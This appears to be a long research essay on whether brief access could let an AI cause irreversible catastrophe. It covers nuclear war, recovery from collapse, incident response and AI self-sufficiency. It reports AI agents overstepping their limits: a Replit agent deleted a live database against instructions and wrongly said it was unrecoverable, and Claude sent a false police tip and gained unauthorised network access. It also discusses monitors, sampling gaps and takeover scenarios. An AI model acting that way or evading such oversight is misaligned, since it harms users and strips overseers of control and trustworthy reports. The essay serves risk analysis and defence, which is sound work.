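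An AI that helped to start a nuclear war would also have little control over how the war went. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) considers it more likely that countries would fire about half of their weapons, whereas some earlier studies assumed they would fire everything. Its example of a large war between major powers involves 2,000 warheads, and its example of a regional war involves 150. After the AI's part was over, people would make most of the decisions that determined whether a war was closer to the first example or the second.

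People have more chances to intervene in a pandemic, but not right away. Omicron spread through half of Europe in about a hundred days, which suggests how far a disease can travel before a new treatment is ready. Border closures and isolation can work sooner and might save enough people to prevent extinction, but the result could still be a catastrophe.

An AI trying to overheat the planet with greenhouse gases would need several years to produce them. People could discover the production at any time and shut it down, and the gases already released would do only part of the damage. If the AI released all of them, people might try to cool the planet artificially or remove the gases, but nobody has done either on anything like that scale.

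### Nuclear winter

RAND's judgement that nuclear war would leave survivors depends partly on how cold the world would get. In a *nuclear winter*, smoke from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, so it stays for years. The smoke blocks sunlight, which cools the ground and makes crops fail. According to the National Academies, sunlight would fall immediately, rainfall would change within two weeks, and the oceans might stay cooler for decades after the smoke had gone.

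The review *Extinction of the human species* reports an estimate by Xia and colleagues that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues predict much less soot and less severe effects. According to the review, nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

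*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) explains that researchers largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet. Most of the dispute is about whether cities burning in a nuclear war would send that much soot so high. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to expect severe cooling, while those at the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests have shaped their judgement, since severe cooling would make a nuclear first strike look self-defeating. Even if they have, the laboratories' models could still be right. A United Nations panel is due to report on the subject in 2027.

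Better smoke models would remove only some of the uncertainty. The National Academies describe a chain from the choice of targets through fires, smoke, climate and harvests to how societies respond, and each step adds uncertainty. If a forecast had five such steps and each could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of 32.

How people respond to food shortages may matter as much as the smoke. The highest estimates of famine deaths assume that countries stop trading food and adapt very little. Models with continued trade and rapid changes in food production suggest that people could prevent many of those deaths, perhaps all of them. They would have to act quickly, because the cold would be worst two or three years after the war and the world's food stores would last about nine months. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear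 War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could disrupt food, water, power and finance far from any explosion, and overwhelm governments when people most needed them.

Some effects would last much longer, but would kill far fewer people than the possible famine. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that ozone damage from a war between India and Pakistan would cause up to 75,000 extra deaths over the following century. Ending the war early would not prevent all of these deaths.

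Nuclear war would be a catastrophe whether or not it caused a nuclear winter. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026) summarizes a Stanford lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, who estimates that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many. The first figure alone is far above Sotala's threshold of ten million, so a war could pass that threshold within a day. Starting a nuclear war is the clearest case of an action that takes minutes and does irreversible harm on a global scale, but it remains doubtful whether an AI could do it with access that people had lent it.

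Headlines can make a catastrophe of this kind look like extinction. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports that a Lancet commission of 37 experts ranked these two highest among 17 threats to health. The article opens with the milder claim that either could end humanity "as we know it". The commission compared threats by the years of healthy life that would be lost. This measure is reasonable for a health commission, but a threat could rank very high on it without any chance of killing everyone.

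### Recovery from collapse

RAND counted any scenario with enough survivors as a failure for the AI. But it also warned that a small, weakened population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the risk of extinction could still be high.

This partly conflicts with the fourth requirement. If a later drought or epidemic could kill the remaining survivors, the AI would not have to be there. Suppose the survivors had a 1% chance of dying out in each year before they recovered. If recovery took ten years, the total risk would be about 10%. If it took a century, the risk would be about 63%. A brief action could then lead to extinction long after the AI had gone, although the AI could not count on it. Whether brief access is enough therefore depends partly on how quickly survivors could recover, and there is little evidence about that.

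Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the collapse of civilisation for the Forethought Foundation, distinguishes two ways a collapse might lead to extinction. People might die out fairly directly, within decades. Or, as Rodriguez considers in a follow-up, they might survive but never regain advanced technology, and eventually be killed by something an advanced society could have prevented. Whether this second outcome happens depends on what the survivors still know and what materials they can reach, so counting who is alive after the first few years can't settle it. Rodriguez calls the work on direct extinction a first step, not a decisive one.

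Industrial civilisation has never collapsed worldwide, so researchers have to rely on partial precedents and models. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover. The share of time a civilisation functions depends partly on how much of it comes back (the recovery fraction) and how long that takes (the recovery delay). A civilisation that functioned for 900 years and then took 100 to recover would have functioned for 90% of that time.

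People can improve both quantities in advance. One proposal is a "recovery kit" of essential knowledge about farming, medicine, power and communication. The seed vault on Svalbard, in the Arctic, already holds more than a million samples from almost every country. Preparations like these make it less likely that one action is enough for a permanent outcome, though they don't shorten the window or stop an AI from acting.

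Location would also affect survival. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself on hardy crops during a nuclear winter. It assumes that all foreign trade stops, even with Australia, and does not count food already stored for export. An isolated country that grew enough food under those conditions could preserve a working society, not only a few thousand people.

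Sienicki and Sienicki require only that a recovered civilisation have enough capacity for a viable human future, not that it reproduce today's institutions or technologies. By that standard, a poorer world without air travel or computers could count as a recovery, provided people still had realistic ways to improve it.

### Technologies that nobody has built yet

RAND examined known threats, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that very rapid technological progress could produce new weapons and so raise the risk of catastrophe or extinction. It cites the invention and mass production of nuclear weapons as a precedent, which helped to multiply the destructive power of the world's explosives ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s. Someone carefully studying the risk of extinction in 1925 would have considered disease, famine and chemical weapons, and would probably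 have concluded, correctly, that none of them was sufficient. But they would have missed nuclear weapons, which became the most important danger a few decades later.

The precedent is also less alarming because, according to RAND, even that enormous increase did not produce a weapon that could kill everyone. A technology that nobody has built is a poor basis for estimating how quickly an AI could do irreversible harm. The technology might act in an hour, but the AI would first have to invent it, make it and test it.

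### Plans that nobody can rehearse

Yudkowsky worries that developers will have to make a powerful AI safe on the first critical try. The AI would face a similar problem in causing a global catastrophe, because it could not practise one and complicated plans often fail the first time.

Military strategists have debated this problem for decades in connection with nuclear first strikes. A country can deter a nuclear attack if it can be sure of hitting back. To escape retaliation, an attacker must therefore destroy or disable virtually all of its opponent's weapons at once, since a single missed submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, discussed with Rodriguez in November 2025 whether AI could make this possible. They think it would be extremely hard for an attacker to be nearly certain of success,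 partly because no one can test such a strike beforehand and partly because the defender can use decoys and other countermeasures.

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of a hundred targets would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all, if the outcomes were independent. In practice they would not be, since one mistaken assumption could make many attacks fail together. That might raise or lower the 37%, but the attacker would have no good way to find out beforehand.

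But a first strike that failed to disarm the enemy and keep the attacker safe would still be a nuclear war, and hundreds of millions of people might die. The objection that a plan is untested is therefore strong against plans that have to succeed completely, such as disarming a country or killing everyone, but weak against an action that does catastrophic harm even when half of it goes wrong.

Doubt also deters only those who care about the result. Ross describes "self-assured destruction", in which the cooling after a successful first strike ruins the attacker as well. That gives a government a strong reason to hold back, but it would not deter a person who wants destruction or an AI with no interest in surviving.

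Winter-Levy thinks fast progress in AI could create dangerous periods when one country's abilities exceed what another can defend against, possibly without the second country knowing. Political and institutional limits would remain, because armed forces take time to test and adopt new technology, and a president might not believe an AI's prediction that a strike would work. These limits apply when an AI advises a government, but they would give less protection against an AI that already had authority to act.

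*Contra EY*, a 2022 LessWrong post responding to Yudkowsky, applies a similar objection to technologies that an AI would have to invent. It contrasts projects that build on existing knowledge with projects that start almost from nothing. Moderna made the first batch of its Covid-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but researchers had first synthesised that type of vaccine 36 years before anybody mass-produced one. Aeroplanes took about 27 years from the Wright brothers' first efforts to mass production. Until an AI has capable robots, it would have to run its experiments through people, and the post predicts that this would take decades however clever the AI is.

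The post then discusses an AI that doesn't care whether it survives. Such an AI could act much sooner, because it would not need to replace the world's supply chains first. According to the post, though, it could either do things that people can already do without AI, in which case AI adds only somewhat to the danger, or rely on new inventions that still need long experiments. The first possibility is still worrying, because AI could give the few people who want a catastrophe the means to cause one, as Bengio fears.

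The historical dates also overstate how much time experiments need, because they include years when hardly anyone was working on the problem or nobody would fund it. An AI might avoid much of that delay and replace some experiments with simulation. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, is the usual example. According to the post, predicting one stable shape is far easier than designing a working machine without testing it. That is true, but it doesn't show that the testing must take thirty years.

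People sometimes succeed at things they have never done before. In July 1969 two astronauts landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after earlier missions had tested almost everything except the landing. An AI might also test the parts of a plan separately. Each test would take time and could expose the plan unless the test looked like ordinary work. The Germanwings co-pilot may have rehearsed his descent, without anyone noticing, on the outbound flight on the morning of the crash.

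## How long access lasts once misuse begins

To stop misuse, people have to notice it, decide what to do and withdraw access, and a delay at any of these steps makes the access last longer.

Suppose an agent starts misusing its cloud account and an alarm goes off twenty minutes later. The employee on duty spends two hours looking for a manager with the authority to close the account, and closing it takes one minute. Letting the employee close the account without asking would save two hours, while a faster way to close accounts would save at most one minute.

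Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adds a step for verifying that the alarm is real. This step is hardest to hurry when a shutdown would itself do a lot of damage, because responding to a false alarm would cause that damage needlessly. Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect and verify than milder ones, but warns that some could unfold faster than people can decide what to do.

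*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from safety engineering that treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within set limits. A system can exceed those limits even when every component does what its designers intended.

### Four incidents

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software error that lasted 45 minutes. According to a 2013 US Securities and Exchange Commission order penalising the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. An old program on that server sent orders without stopping and turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

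Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, starting 89 minutes before the open. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in. Once the losses began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, but this started the old program on those servers too and made the problem worse.

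The security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers on 19 July 2024. It said it withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not fix those that had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of these by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its customers' Windows computers were back online by 29 July.

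Unlike those two failures, one in July 2025 involved an AI agent. The software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent made by Replit. According to his posts at the time, the agent deleted the app's live database even though he had told it not to change anything. Its messages wrongly indicated that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is Anthropic's own account of the fourth case, a set of incidents after which the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies, but Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal real-world effect.

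In one incident, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

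| Case | Time to do the harm | Time to notice | Time to withdraw access | Time to repair the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | First warning 89 minutes before trading began, but nobody acted on it | 45 minutes | Never: the money was gone |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Up to 78 minutes | Less than 78 minutes | 78 minutes | 10 days for about 99% of computers |
| Replit's agent, 2025 | Seconds | Shortly afterwards | Too late to matter | Days at most |
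| False police tip, 2026 | One form submission | 72 days | Too late to matter | No repair needed |

A shorter window would have helped Knight most, because its losses grew for as long as the orders continued. It would also have spared some of CrowdStrike's customers, but it would not have helped computers that had already received the update. The database deletion and the false tip were each complete almost as soon as they began. If Anthropic had discovered the tip after 72 seconds instead of 72 days, the police would still have received it, though they would have known sooner that it was false.

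In those two cases, the harm was limited because Lemkin could restore the data and because the police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective. Withdrawing access did not limit the harm in either case. The police have not explained why the tip went to spam, and it would be unwise to count on the same luck again.

According to ABC News, Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A monitor that checked only whether Claude followed those instructions could have let the tip through.

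These cases do not show how long access typically lasts once misuse begins, because people write long reports about failures that got out of hand and rarely about accounts that were closed within seconds.

### How long misuse can go unnoticed

Anthropic took even longer to notice an earlier incident, which dated from January and which it found only in August. The incident is one of four cases covered in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic had found the other three cases by the end of July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the January case while collecting transcripts to share with METR,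 a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but the people who designed the search already knew what those four looked like, so it may have missed incidents that looked different.

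Anthropic began investigating in July because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Better statistics exist on human intruders in computer networks. *M-Trends 2025*, a report by the security company Mandiant, found that intruders in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2024 went undetected for a median of 11 days. The median was 10 days when victims discovered the intrusion themselves and 26 days when an outside organisation told them. CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* found that criminal intruders took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another. The fastest took 51 seconds.

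Eleven days is 330 times as long as 48 minutes. The comparison is rough because the two companies studied different intrusions, one figure is a median and the other an average, and both leave out intruders who were never caught. But the gap is so large that better data probably wouldn't close it. A skilled intruder can usually do a great deal before the victim notices.

An AI agent's principal should have some advantages over the victim of a break-in, because it knows that the agent is there, can record everything the agent does and can close the agent's accounts. But misuse can be harder to notice because the agent is supposed to be there. An unknown person logging in at three in the morning looks suspicious, but an agent may routinely work through the night.

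### How much work fits into a window

METR's best-known measure of AI capability is the *time horizon*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in 50% of attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and has doubled about every 3.6 months.

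The 27 hours are how long the task takes a person, not how long an AI needs for it or can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write working code at the first attempt and look fewer things up.

Suppose an agent works five times as fast as a person. It would finish a task that takes a person 27 hours in about five and a half hours. In a 45-minute window like Knight's, it could do three and three-quarter hours of human work. That is well within its ability, so the short window limits it. In the 11 days that a typical intruder goes unnoticed, it could do 1,320 hours of human work. Its ability would then be the limit, because no public model can reliably carry out a single task that long.

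If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be about ten times as long in a year. The same agent could then attempt tasks that take a person 270 hours, and would need a little over two days for each. A detection delay of the same length would become more dangerous, because AI systems could do more in that time.

This applies only to work in which each step depends on the last. METR points out that a thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand systems could each solve one. Under the same assumption about speed, a thousand copies of an agent could do 3,750 hours of human work in 45 minutes. A harmful project that divides neatly into small pieces could therefore fit into a much shorter window than the time horizon suggests, although many copies working at once might be easier to notice.

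There are three reasons not to treat these figures as forecasts of what an AI could do in a real attack. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) warns that time horizons differ greatly between fields and had been 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen, as a person would. The estimates are also imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the best estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the plausible range ran from under two hours to more than twenty. Finally, METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, unlike a plan to cause a catastrophe.

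A 50% success rate would also be much too low for a plan that has to work the first time. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, although the agents' 50% time horizons were already several hours. METR has no estimate for 99% reliability and says that making one would require about 300 very different tasks of each length.

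Trying again would not necessarily help either. In METR's tests of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of a little over two hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model that fails at a task because it lacks a necessary skill will probably keep failing, however long its access lasts.

### Slowing the action down

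People can protect themselves by making harmful actions take longer. For example, a bank can hold a large transfer for a day before sending it. In the earlier model, in which borrowed access lasts a day on average, adding a one-day hold to a plan that takes one hour would cut its chance of success from 96% to 35%. This assumes that people are as likely to catch the misuse during the hold as at any other time, and a hold doesn't help if nobody checks the transfer before the money is sent.

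Another option is to require a second person's approval. According to the SEC, Knight had no second technician check that the new code had reached all eight servers. A check lasting a few minutes might have prevented the firm's $460 million loss.

Approval works less well when there is a lot to approve. If an agent asks for permission 500 times a day and the reviewer spends a minute on each request, the reviews take more than eight hours. Most reviewers would soon start to skim. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026 with the simulated tasks it uses to train its models. Automatic checks flagged flawed tasks faster than staff could deal with them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A principal therefore does better to require approval only for the few actions that could do great harm, and to make sure the reviewer has time to understand them.

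After a faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in stages, starting with a small group of computers. If the faulty update had first gone to only 1% of the computers that crashed, and CrowdStrike had noticed the problem before the next stage, 85,000 would have crashed. But staging catches only harm that shows up before the next stage begins, so an update that did nothing for a month and then failed everywhere would have passed every stage.

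All of these measures also slow down useful work. An AI system that protects a network against an intruder who moves in 51 seconds cannot wait for a committee to approve each action. The principal could let such a system take quick defensive actions that are easy to undo, such as disconnecting one computer, and require approval for any other action.

### Shortening the window

A permission that expires ends an agent's access even if nobody has noticed the misuse. If the agent's login lasts one hour and misuse is equally likely to begin at any moment, the agent will have 30 minutes left on average and never more than an hour. This protection disappears if the login is renewed automatically.

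Stix and colleagues recommend first asking whether an AI system needs a given affordance at all, then granting only the permissions its task requires, following the long-standing computer security principle of *least privilege*. They also warn that more advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances. A login that expires every hour is a weak safeguard if the person renewing it does whatever the system recommends.

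In 2026, Anthropic applied the same principle internally, reducing the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold its models or its customers' data. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless someone has specifically allowed it.

How much monitoring shortens a misbehaving AI's access depends largely on when the monitoring happens. Before the July incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests were over. Suppose a company reviews 5% of transcripts at random. If an AI system misbehaves in twenty runs, the company has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of them. If it misbehaves in only one, the chance is 5%, and the review happens after the run has finished. Sampling is therefore good for detecting repeated misbehavior but poor for stopping a single disastrous action, which is the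 danger that worries people who think brief access is enough for a catastrophe.

After the incidents, Anthropic introduced an automatic monitor for attempts to break out of a test environment. When the monitor detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The system therefore loses access before people investigate, which reverses the usual order. When the monitor recognises an action in time, access ends effectively as soon as misuse begins.

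Recognising which actions to stop is difficult. A search of old transcripts can use broad criteria, as Anthropic's did when its first pass picked out 9.2 million. A monitor that stopped work that often would interrupt one run in every 52, nearly always without good reason, and the staff would soon want to turn it off. A monitor that acts immediately has to be more selective, so it will miss more.

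Once an alarm has gone off, preparation can save the time people would otherwise spend working out what to do. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in an incident like this, so they tried to diagnose the fault while the system went on trading. They could have stopped the losses without a diagnosis if they had had a way to halt all the orders at once and had practiced using it.

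Gruetzemacher recommends different preparations for accidents and for deliberate attempts by an AI to escape human control. An accident usually stops when something breaks the connection that drives it, so the best response is an automatic circuit breaker that resets quickly, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too far. An AI working against its overseers may adapt to whatever they do, so Gruetzemacher proposes increasingly drastic measures that people authorise one at a time. These range from closer monitoring to shutting down power supplies, even though a shutdown could do catastrophic damage.

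Deciding can be the slowest part, especially with the drastic measures. An employee can close one account on a suspicion because doing so does little harm, but officials will need more than that to cut off a country's electricity, and they might still be arguing about the evidence when the AI's access ended without their intervention. Gruetzemacher therefore wants societies to prepare for the shutdown as well as for the AI, with reserves of food and medicine and backup sources of power. Officials are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they expect people to survive it.

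People who shut off an AI's access also have to be able to sustain the shutdown. Gruetzemacher notes that if they restore access before dealing with the threat, they face the same threat again. If a hospital can manage for only six hours without its network, a shutdown that needs to last a week will probably end early. Anthropic could pause some of its tests and training for weeks because nobody's life depended on them.

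Stix and colleagues think society will need emergency plans for as long as it relies on highly capable AI systems, because ordinary malfunctions would still happen even if researchers learned to give those systems the right goals. The failures at Knight and CrowdStrike support this view, since each did enormous damage in little more than an hour without involving a system with bad goals.

### Making the harm reversible

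How quickly an action happens hardly matters if people can undo it. Lemkin's database was deleted in seconds but was restored from a copy. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to get high scores without doing its tasks properly. The company went back to a version saved before the problem began and lost three days of training.

Backed-up data is permanently lost only when the original and every copy are gone. The copies have to be stored where the agent has no permission to alter them, and someone should test periodically that they work. Lemkin's case also suggests that people should not rely on the system that did the damage to tell them whether the damage is permanent.

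Backups protect data against destruction much better than against disclosure. If an agent deletes a company's list of its customers' medical conditions, the company can restore it, but if the agent publishes the list, the company can't make people forget it. Backups also can't bring back people who have died or recover money lost in a market, which then belongs to someone else, as Knight found.

Resilience is the nearest equivalent to a backup when a whole society is harmed. A country with several months' food in storage can recover from a failed harvest that would otherwise cause a famine. Gruetzemacher argues that investments in resilience can make recovery possible, though extremely costly, after some incidents that would otherwise be irrecoverable. These investments are also easier to agree on than limits on AI development, because they are useful in floods, wars and power cuts. But resilience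 takes years to build, so the work has to start before an incident does.

### When withdrawal comes too late

If CrowdStrike had given up its ability to update its customers' computers 78 minutes after releasing the faulty update, none of the crashed machines would have restarted, because the damage no longer depended on that access. Anyone trying to limit the harm at that stage has to deal with the process causing it, as with the forest fire.

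Plans for containing AI do not always account for harm that continues after the system is shut down. Gruetzemacher's containment measures target five things an AI system needs to operate on a global scale: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. This makes sense if the danger comes from what the system will do next. But if it has already helped to start a pandemic, the disease would keep spreading even if people shut down every data centre in the world.

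Shutting down networks and power might even make things worse, because doctors, vaccine makers and food distributors would need them. Officials would therefore have to work out whether the AI could still affect the outcome before taking the most drastic measures, and they might have very little time.

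## Whether an AI could outlast the people it harms

AI Impacts argues that an AI would doom itself by killing everyone. This holds only while AI systems need people, so it matters when, if ever, they could keep running without human help.

### What an AI would have to do for itself

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, counts an AI population as self-sufficient only if it could keep multiplying indefinitely after everyone died. Most urgently, it would need robots to keep it switched on by maintaining the power supply and data centres, and eventually replacing whatever wore out. For a while, the AI systems could multiply by making their software more efficient and running more copies on the same chips. After that, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power stations. Over longer periods, they would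 have to find new raw materials as the old ones ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

An AI that could do all this might still not outlast people if it relied on them to do the work. Suppose it could run a power station through robots, but people still did the job. If those people died, the power might fail before the AI could build and install the robots. Cotra expects only a short gap between AI being able to do such work and actually doing it, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

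Like AI Impacts, Cotra thinks AI systems would have to be able to manage without people before they killed everyone. But she finds it plausible that they could take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did essential physical work. She therefore warns against waiting until AI systems are self-sufficient before taking precautions.

Even a self-sufficient AI population might find people very useful. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages in automating an industry. At *adequacy*, machines can produce something without people, however slowly. At *parity*, removing the machines would slow the work more than removing the people. At *supremacy*, removing the people would speed it up, as in chess, where a human partner only hinders a computer. So far, every major industry would produce nothing without people. Tractors and combine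 harvesters, for example, would stand idle in the fields. AI systems that had only just reached adequacy in producing chips and power could survive everyone's death, but they might lose nearly all their output, so they would still have a good reason to keep people alive.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In a debate with her in Asterisk, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and robots, gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

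An older estimate is closer to Lee's. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, lists 21 technologies that AI systems would need, from self-repair to finding raw materials, and concludes that complete independence could take more than a century, though human help could shorten this a lot. The estimate is weak evidence because Yamakawa got the difficulty ratings by asking language models.

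Lee mainly argues that physical technology takes longer to spread than people expect. Six years before the debate, he wrote about small robots that delivered lunches on a university campus. They worked well and he thought they would soon be everywhere, but they still aren't. Lee suspects that repairs, human help and thin profits held them back. Once somebody has a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, Lee expects it to take another ten to twenty years before there are 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones.

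He also thinks such a robot is a long way off. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it, a task much harder for robots than dancing. A human body also works for decades and heals when cut, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful without a redesign. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do a lot, perhaps after people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

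The two also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies may train AI systems on this knowledge while the experts are still around, because automating their work would be profitable. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her first answer is the better one for an AI that has just killed everyone, because its power supply might fail before it had learned enough by trial and error.

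Lee and Cotra disagree about whether automating the experts would be profitable. Lee doubts that a chip factory would run much faster without people, so its owner might save little more than their salaries. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more factories, since AI companies want far more chips than the leading manufacturer, TSMC, can make. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that expertise is the scarce resource and that it would be as hard to transfer to an AI as to America.

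Lee's strongest point is that businesses have little reason to automate the last few tasks in a job. A robot bolted to a factory floor may do 99% of a job more cheaply than a humanoid could, while a person brings it parts and fixes it when it breaks. Hiring that person is cheaper than automating the remaining 1%, but the machine would stop if everyone died. Ordinary commerce could therefore automate nearly everything and still leave AI systems dependent on people. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these scattered tasks, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. An AI seeking independence might also pay to automate the last 1% when no business would, although people might question the spending.

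Cotra thinks highly intelligent AI systems might skip humanoid robots and develop machines that copy themselves, based on principles from biology. Lee replies that people have built aircraft that outperform birds in some respects, but are nowhere near building one that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. He concedes that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but says it might take decades. This possibility makes both forecasts less certain, because robot sales don't indicate how soon such machines might be built.

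### Robots in 2026

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing quickly from a low base. Manufacturers shipped about 18,000 in 2025, according to CGTN (2026). TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 at about 19,100. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites the head of an industry body for a figure of more than 40,000 from China alone. The counts probably differ because the sources define "humanoid" differently. The latest figure, in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026), is 16,500 for the third quarter, up 347% on a year earlier.

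Most of these robots don't do the kind of work an AI would need. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) found that over 60% went into entertainment, research and collecting training data, 13% into manufacturing and 5% into warehouses and logistics. TechNode counts more than 70% as being in industrial or commercial use, which is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's figures unless "commercial" includes entertainment.

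Robots' abilities are harder to judge than their numbers. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a demonstration video may show the one success in a hundred attempts. Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, points out that someone behind the scenes is often controlling the robot remotely. But Black also reports that the newest robots from the American company Agility charge faster and work longer between charges, though they remain expensive.

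MIT Technology Review, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), found that the most advanced robots can do complicated tasks they have seen before but will very probably fail at anything outside their training. One company has reported early signs of progress from a system that nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer without training on that task. These failures support Cotra's view that the brain is the bottleneck. They also show how far it has to improve, because an AI alone in the world would constantly face breakdowns that nobody had trained it to fix.

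Cotra expects the improvement to come from AI research. Once AI systems contribute more to that research than people do, which she thinks could happen within a few years, their successors might learn new physical skills from a tiny fraction of the data that robots need today, though the robots would still have to be built. Lee's precedents from lunch deliveries and taxis are weak evidence against such an improvement, because no technology has yet sped up its own development in that way.

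IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that makers will ship more than 510,000 humanoid robots in 2030, after growth of nearly 95% a year. If that growth continued, which is far from certain, the total ever built would pass ten million in 2034 and 100 million in 2037. There might then be enough robots within roughly Cotra's ten years, depending on how many an AI economy needs.

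How long each robot lasts matters just as much. On the same assumptions, makers would build about seven million robots in 2034. If each worked for ten years, nearly every humanoid ever built would still be running, but if each wore out after a week, only about 140,000 would be running at any time.

Specialised robots are far more common than humanoids. According to IFR (2026), factories had five million industrial robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, over thirty times the number of humanoids shipped. This fits Lee's expectation that most automation will pair a specialised machine with a person. Lee says he will take a rapid spread of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he was wrong.

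### Rebuilding from what is left

Cotra's test is whether AI systems could keep an industrial economy going. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks much less might be enough. He imagines that everyone is dead and that one AI, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, is running on a single chip powered by a solar panel and controlling two robots. Each time the robots salvage another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots also build more robots from scavenged parts and repair one another.

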